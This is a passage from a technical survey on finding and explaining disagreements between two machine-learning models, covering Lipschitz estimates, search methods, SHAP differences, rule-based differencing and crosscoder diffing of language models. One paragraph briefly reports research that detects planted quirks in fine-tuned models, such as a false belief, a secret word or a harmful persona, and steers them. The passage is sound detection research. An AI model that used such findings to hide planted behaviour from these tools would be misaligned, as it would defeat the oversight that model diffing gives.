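If no proven Lipschitz constant is available, one can be estimated, but the estimate is not a proven bound. CLEVER, a method for scoring the robustness of a single network, samples many points around an input and computes the gradient at each. It fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest gradients and uses the distribution's upper limit as the local Lipschitz constant. From this it estimates how far the input can move before the network changes its answer. One could estimate a constant for $\Delta$ in the same way and use it in DOO or on a grid.

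Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's score is supposed to be a lower limit on the change needed to fool the network. When masking hides the steep gradients, the score is too high and the network looks safer than it is. The corresponding mistake in comparing two networks would be to underestimate the maximum deviation.

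*On Extensions of CLEVER* responds that CLEVER avoids saturation by using scores from before the final layer, and samples so many points that it will probably escape small regions with masked gradients. It concedes that layers without a derivative remain a concern. This reply makes CLEVER more credible as an estimate, but doesn't answer Goodfellow's main point. The running example has no masking, yet 1,000 sampled slopes are all zero with probability 0.135. The estimated constant would then be zero, and so would the supposed upper bound on the deviation. If at least one sample lands in the bump, the largest sampled slope is 800, which is the correct constant. The samples alone can't show whether a reported zero is correct.

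### Choosing a search and reporting it

With only a few inputs and a proven Lipschitz constant, DOO is the best choice because it produces an upper bound as well as a witness. Without a constant, SOO is a reasonable replacement, and Bayesian optimisation is worth trying if each query takes a lot of compute. With hundreds of inputs and access to the weights, gradient search from many starting points is usually the first method to try. Evolutionary search is an option if the gradients are unavailable or uninformative, or if the inputs are discrete. The methods also work well together. For example, gradient searches can start from the inputs with the largest deviations in a large collection of real inputs.

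Testing the search on a disagreement whose location is known gives a rough idea of what it can detect. One can add a small bump to a copy of the reference network, as the three extra units do in the running example, and count how often the search finds it. If the search never finds planted bumps of a certain width, its failure to find one of that width between the real networks is very weak evidence that none exists. A search that finds planted bumps may still miss real ones.

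A report should give the deviation measure and the certification set, including any radius. It should also give the number of queries, the number of restarts, how many restarts reached the best value, and whether that value was still rising when the search stopped. It should include the best witness and both models' outputs on it so that others can check the result. If the report gives an upper bound, it should state which Lipschitz constant the bound relies on and whether that constant is proven or only estimated.

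The main number reported should be "the largest deviation found", because a search without a certificate can't show that it has found the maximum. In the running example, the largest deviation found in DOO's first 1,023 queries is 0.64, at $x = 0.7002$. That is enough to reject the new network at a tolerance of 0.5, but not at 0.7.

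## Explaining a disagreement once it has been found

A witness proves that two networks disagree, but it doesn't show what the disagreement depends on. Once a search has found a witness, post hoc explanations can indicate which features, which surrounding region or which internal component of a network matters. They can't bound the maximum deviation.

### Attributing the difference at one witness

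The most direct method is to treat $f - f_0$ as a single model and attribute its output to the features. SHAP suits this because its scores, known as Shapley values, are linear in the model. A feature's score for $f - f_0$ is its score for $f$ minus its score for $f_0$, so anyone who has already computed the scores for both models only needs to subtract them.

The two invented mortgage trees show how this works. Their largest deviation, 0.6, occurs for an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 45% and a loan of 90% of the property's value. As the baseline, take an applicant with 35% and 70%. We need both models' outputs for every mixture of the two applicants:

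| Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | $f_0$ | $f$ | $f - f_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 45% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 35% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 45% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Raising the debt ratio changes the difference by −0.25 if we do it before raising the loan, and by −0.65 if we do it afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.45. Raising the loan doesn't change the difference if we do it first, but changes it by −0.4 if we do it second, so its Shapley value is −0.2. The two values add up to −0.65, the whole change from 0.05 to −0.6. Since $f_0$ outputs 0.9 in every row, both of its Shapley values are zero, and the change comes entirely from $f$.

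Attributing each model's output separately and then subtracting the scores can reveal more than attributing the difference alone. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 55% and a loan of 70%, the trees $f$ and $f_0$ output 0.7 and 0.2. Only the debt ratio differs from the baseline, and its score is −0.25 for $f$ and −0.7 for $f_0$. The debt lowers both outputs, and it lowers $f_0$'s more. The score for the difference, 0.45, could be misread on its own as meaning that debt raises $f$'s output.

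The subtraction is valid only if both explanations use the same background data and the same output scale. Explaining each version of a model against its own training set creates spurious differences. In the running example, suppose the background is uniform on $[0,1]$ for $f$ and on $[0, 0.5]$ for $f_0$. At $x = 0.3$, where the networks agree exactly, the scores are −0.2008 and 0.05, an apparent gap of 0.25. The difference $f - f_0$ must also keep its sign, because the Shapley values of $|f - f_0|$ are not the differences between the two models' scores.

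LIME's scores are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression, which are also linear in the model's outputs. If both models are run on the same perturbed inputs with the same weights, subtracting their scores therefore gives the scores for $f - f_0$. But users often set LIME to keep only a few features, and the selected features may then differ between the models. A feature that appears in only one list may have narrowly missed selection for the other. Running LIME once on $f - f_0$ avoids this.

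The scores also depend on how a method handles interactions. In the mortgage example, the loan matters only if the debt ratio is above 40%. Shapley values split this joint effect equally, but another method could split it differently. *GRANITE* (2026) reduces such conflicts by dividing the input space into a few regions within which two explanations agree as closely as possible. In the mortgage example, splitting at debt ratios of 40% and 50% would remove the interaction, because within each band the difference depends only on the loan.

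These explanations are useful only at inputs where the models disagree. In the running example, the Shapley value of the difference at $x = 0.7$ is 0.7992, which is the deviation of 0.8 minus its mean of 0.0008. At $x = 0.3$ it is −0.0008, which gives no indication that the models disagree at $x = 0.7$.

### The smallest change that removes the disagreement

With a single input feature, an attribution can only restate the size of the deviation. A counterfactual is more informative because it gives the smallest change to the witness that removes the disagreement. At $x = 0.7$ in the running example, moving the input by 0.001 in either direction makes the two networks' outputs equal. If a deviation of up to 0.5 is acceptable, a move of 0.000375 is enough. Such small distances suggest that the disagreement is a narrow artefact rather than a broad difference in what the networks have learned.

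Suppose the tolerance is 0.25 for the mortgage applicant whose deviation is 0.6. Reducing the loan to 80% of the property's value lowers the deviation to 0.2, while reducing the debt ratio to 40% lowers it to 0.05. Raising the debt ratio just above 50% also brings the deviation within the tolerance, because both models then give the applicant a low score. This last change would be bad advice for the applicant, but an investigator can learn from it that the conflict concerns a band of moderate debt. Which of the three changes is smallest depends on how we weigh a percentage point of debt against a percentage point of loan.

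*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes Discrepancy Interval Generation (DIG) as an earlier method that uses counterfactual intervals to explain where models trained on the same data disagree. Rida and colleagues object that DIG doesn't describe the whole region of disagreement. A single counterfactual has the same limitation, because it locates only one edge of the region. For neural networks, a search may also miss the smallest input change that reaches that edge, so the smallest change found gives only an upper limit on the distance to it.

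### Rules for where two models differ

To describe a whole region, Rida and colleagues train a decision tree to predict disagreement. Their method, DeltaXplainer, works as follows.

1. Pool the training data of the two models.
2. Run both models on every example, and label the example 1 if their predicted classes differ and 0 if they agree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels, with a minimum number of examples per leaf.
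4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule.

They tested the method on pairs of random forests, with the second forest also trained on data they had deliberately altered. On a synthetic loan dataset with a large shift in age, salary and education, the method returned four rules. One covers applicants with a salary above 170,825, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62. Other rules require an age above 109 or 129. The shift had created such ages in the training data, so the rules are correct about the forests, but some describe people who can't exist.

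In *What Changed?*, Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) approximate each model with a separate set of if-then rules and then compare the sets. Their main difficulty is that many different rule sets can fit a model about equally well, so two sets may differ even when the models barely do. They therefore add a penalty for dropping any of the first model's rules when fitting the second, a step they call grounding. They then use an algorithm to pair up the rules so that total similarity is as high as possible, measuring similarity either by how many data points both rules cover or by how many conditions they share.

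In tests on seven datasets, Nair and colleagues chose one rule, flipped the labels of training examples that only this rule covered, and retrained the model. When they flipped most of the labels and kept the grounding penalty small, the comparison nearly always flagged the altered rule. A high penalty made old rules persist after the data stopped supporting them. Detecting the altered rule is easier than finding an unknown disagreement, because the altered region was already large enough to have its own rule.

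The rule sets can also be inaccurate. For a random forest and a boosted ensemble trained on the Adult Income data, the rule sets had a similarity of only 0.44. But the forest's rules gave the wrong label for 19% of cases, so some of the apparent differences between the models may be errors in the approximation.

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) makes the two approximations easier to compare by growing them as one tree. At each node, the algorithm looks for a split that separates the labels of both models well. Once one more split could perfectly separate one model's labels, the tree divides into two branches, one for each model, which grow independently up to a fixed depth. The algorithm then intersects the leaves of each such pair of branches and reports the overlaps where the labels differ. This resembles the exact procedure for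 two decision trees, except that the trees here only approximate the models.

On average, the joint tree needed 21 rules to describe the differences, compared with 337 for two separately fitted trees, but its recall was about 23% lower in relative terms.

Haldar and colleagues also describe an advertising model that predicted too many purchases among people who don't own their homes. A bias correction was meant to fix this, but the joint tree's rules showed that, for members of this group outside the ages of 25 to 34, the corrected model predicted purchases where the original hadn't.

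*VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe, in words instead of rules, how two tabular classifiers differ. These descriptions may be easier to read, but they need testing just as rules do.

### Why rules miss rare disagreements

To test a set of rules, one runs both models on held-out examples and compares their actual disagreements with those the rules predict. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules predict. Accuracy is much less informative, because rules that never predict a disagreement are 99% accurate if the models agree on 99% of examples.

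DeltaXplainer's results, averaged over ten runs with no restriction on leaf size, show the problem. For "shift", Rida and colleagues moved the features by a large fixed amount, and for "noise", they added small random errors.

| Data | Change | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Shift | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Electricity prices | Noise | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
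| Synthetic loans | Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic loans | Noise | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In another version of the loan data, recall after adding noise was 0.01, and accuracy was again 0.99. Requiring each leaf to contain at least 1% of the examples removed every rule for noise in the loan data.

Haldar and colleagues found a similar spread across 13 datasets. For each dataset, they compared the two models with the largest gap in accuracy and the two with the smallest. These are some of the results for joint trees of depth 6:

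| Dataset | Models | Examples with different labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Neural network, boosted trees | 20% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Magic | Neural network, decision tree | 11% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| HELOC | Boosted trees, random forest | 17% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Waveform | Neural network, random forest | 11% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The rules for the Waveform pair were no more precise than random guessing, which would have a precision equal to the share of examples the two models label differently. An extra round of splitting inside the reported regions raised precision by 11% on average, in relative terms, but lowered recall by 15%.

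These results depend on how closely the disagreements cluster as well as how often they occur. Frequency alone doesn't fully explain them, since HELOC's 17% is close to Adult Income's 20%. A few boxes can describe a compact region, but not thousands of small pockets scattered along a boundary between classes.

A rare disagreement adds a sampling problem. If we draw 10,000 inputs uniformly in the running example and label those with a deviation above 0.5, we will label about seven or eight. If each leaf of the tree must hold at least 100 inputs, even the best leaf will contain more than 90 on which the models agree, so the tree will predict agreement everywhere. A test set of 3,000 inputs may not reveal this failure, because it has about a one in ten chance of containing no deviation above 0.5, in which case recall is undefined.

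A known witness largely solves this problem. If we draw the 10,000 inputs from between 0.69 and 0.71, about 375 of them have a deviation above 0.5, and a tree can recover the interval from roughly 0.6996 to 0.7004. This requires labelling inputs by whether the deviation exceeds a threshold instead of by whether the predicted classes differ. Haldar and colleagues suggest such a threshold for extending their method to regression, but it is also useful for classifiers, since the largest deviation may not change the predicted class.

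### Comparing the insides of two language models

Rules work only if a reader can understand the input features, and Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem. For language models, researchers instead use *model diffing*, which compares internal activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They usually compare a base model with a fine-tuned copy, which is trained further for a purpose such as chat.

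A crosscoder is a small auxiliary network that looks for concepts in both models' activations. It learns a list of *latents*, each with one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned one. For a given token, an encoder assigns each latent $j$ a strength $z_j \ge 0$, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs both activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

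Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping few latents active. If fine-tuning introduced a new concept, its latent should have a long direction in the fine-tuned model and a direction of length zero in the base model. Researchers compare the two lengths to find latents that seem to belong to only one model, then read the texts that activate those latents most strongly to learn what they represent.

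In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many latents that looked new were artefacts of the training. The original crosscoder keeps few latents active through an L1 penalty, which grows with the length of both directions. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length. For the base model, the crosscoder minimises $(0.1 - d)^2 + 0.2d$, so the best length is zero, while the best length for the chat model is 0.9. The concept therefore appears exclusive to the chat model, although both models contain it. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

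In the other artefact, *latent decoupling*, both models contain a concept, but the crosscoder uses one latent to represent it in the chat model and different latents to represent it in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents with the same direction, one apparently exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model.

Their test for these artefacts, *latent scaling*, finds the multiple of the latent's chat-model direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. To tell the artefacts apart, they apply the same test to what the crosscoder reconstructed and to what it left out. Shrunken concepts show up in the part left out, and decoupled ones in the reconstruction.

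Minder and colleagues applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Both artefacts were common among the 3,176 latents that a standard crosscoder had classified as exclusive to the chat model. They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and doesn't penalise the length of their vectors. This nearly eliminated the artefacts and left more latents that were truly specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request. They also checked that these latents helped close the gap between the two models' predictions, which matters because a change in activations need not affect the output.

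BatchTopK doesn't help much when fine-tuning has changed only one narrow behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training objective. A rare, small change in activations hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its few active latents for concepts both models share. A surrogate with high average fidelity misses a narrow bump for a similar reason.

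Kassem and colleagues' version sets aside 80% of the latents for differences and adds a term to the objective that makes those latents predict the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. It also trains on responses that each model wrote to general prompts, where differences in behaviour tend to be more visible. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have one known peculiarity, such as a false belief, a secret word or a harmful persona. For each model, they examined the three latents whose directions differed most in length between the base and fine-tuned versions. Adding or subtracting those directions while the model wrote its answers strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour.

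The method did better than other approaches based on sparse latents, but only matched a simpler baseline called the Activation Difference Lens. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes it, the lens runs both models on generic text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first few token positions. It then decodes these averages into likely tokens, and also adds them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model has learned. A language model uses the results to describe the fine-tuning. This works because narrow fine-tuning shifts activations even on unrelated text. The paper adds a variant that first estimates how the shift would affect the final layer, which brings the explanation closer to the outputs.

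*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a model trained to describe activations in words and applies it to the difference between two activations, without using a list of latents. The paper calls this approach promising, but argues that its descriptions can be trusted only if the mapping from activations to words preserves how concepts combine.

These methods all look for changes across many texts rather than for the worst disagreement, and a behaviour that appears only after one unusual phrase might barely affect the average. The ten models in the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests also had a planted change that the researchers knew about, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may change many things at once. If a search has found a prompt on which the two models differ, we can check which latents are active on that prompt and test whether removing them reduces the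 deviation.

### Different explanations do not imply different outputs

Explanations can differ a lot between models that agree, so comparing two models' explanations can't replace the search for a disagreement. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets. He kept only the test examples to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% on average. For each pair of models, he compared how SHAP ranked the features, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

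The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. For 200 people in the Adult Income data to whom a boosted ensemble and logistic regression gave the same label, the ensemble's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. In a separate comparison, pairs of neural networks had a mean correlation of only 0.552, so a retrained network may well rank features differently even where its decisions stay the same.

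These models agreed on labels but not necessarily on scores. If one model gives a defendant a 55% risk and another gives 95%, both may label the defendant "high risk", but their SHAP values must add up to different totals. Some of the difference in SHAP values may therefore reflect a real deviation between the models. The comparison between trees and logistic regression also used two different SHAP algorithms, which may have lowered the correlation.

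Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model and supports this with a control in which two boosted ensembles, trained on the same data with different random seeds, had a correlation of exactly 1. This control is weak because the software does no random sampling by default, so the two runs probably produced the same model.

Two models can have different attributions even if their scores are identical on every input that can occur in practice. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and two models give every real person the same score, but one uses the centimetres column and the other uses the inches column. SHAP computes attributions by combining one person's centimetres with another person's inches, so it credits a different feature in each model. The maximum deviation between the models is still zero if the certification set contains only records in which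 the two heights match.

Two models can also have identical SHAP scores and still disagree. If $f$ equals $f_0 + 0.5$, the deviation is 0.5 at every input, but every SHAP score is the same for both models. This is because the scores are relative to each model's own average.

### Checking an explanation

An explanation of a witness is a hypothesis about which features cause the deviation, and we can test it by changing those features and measuring the deviation again. In the mortgage example, the loan's score is −0.2, but resetting the loan to its baseline value reduces the deviation from 0.6 to 0.2. This reduction is twice the size of the score because the loan and the debt ratio act together. The test is therefore a better way than the score to find out what happens when one feature changes.

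A wrong explanation can pass the test of changing a feature it is based on and checking that the disagreement disappears. Suppose two networks take ten features and disagree only in a tiny cube. A small change to any feature removes the disagreement, so an explanation based on any one of them would pass. We should therefore also change the features that aren't in the explanation, and copy the values that are into inputs where the models agree, to see if the disagreement appears. In the mortgage trees, giving any applicant a debt ratio of 45% and a loan of 90% produces a deviation of 0.6, while changing the debt ratio alone produces at most 0.2 if the loan was small. The altered inputs must stay inside the certification set, or the test may measure behaviour that doesn't matter.

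The same tests work for internal components. We can remove a latent's contribution on the witness prompt and recompute the total variation between the two models' next-token distributions. For comparison, we can subtract a random vector of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will change the output.

An explanation of a region should also hold for witnesses that we didn't use to produce it. We can test this by repeating the search from new starting points and counting how many of the new witnesses fall inside the region. We can also sample inside the region to check whether the rule covers too much, and search the rest of the certification set to see what it leaves out. For the mortgage trees, the rule "debt ratio above 40% and at most 50%, loan above 80%" describes every applicant with a deviation of 0.6. A search outside it still finds the deviation of 0.5 in the opposite direction,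 which needs its own explanation.
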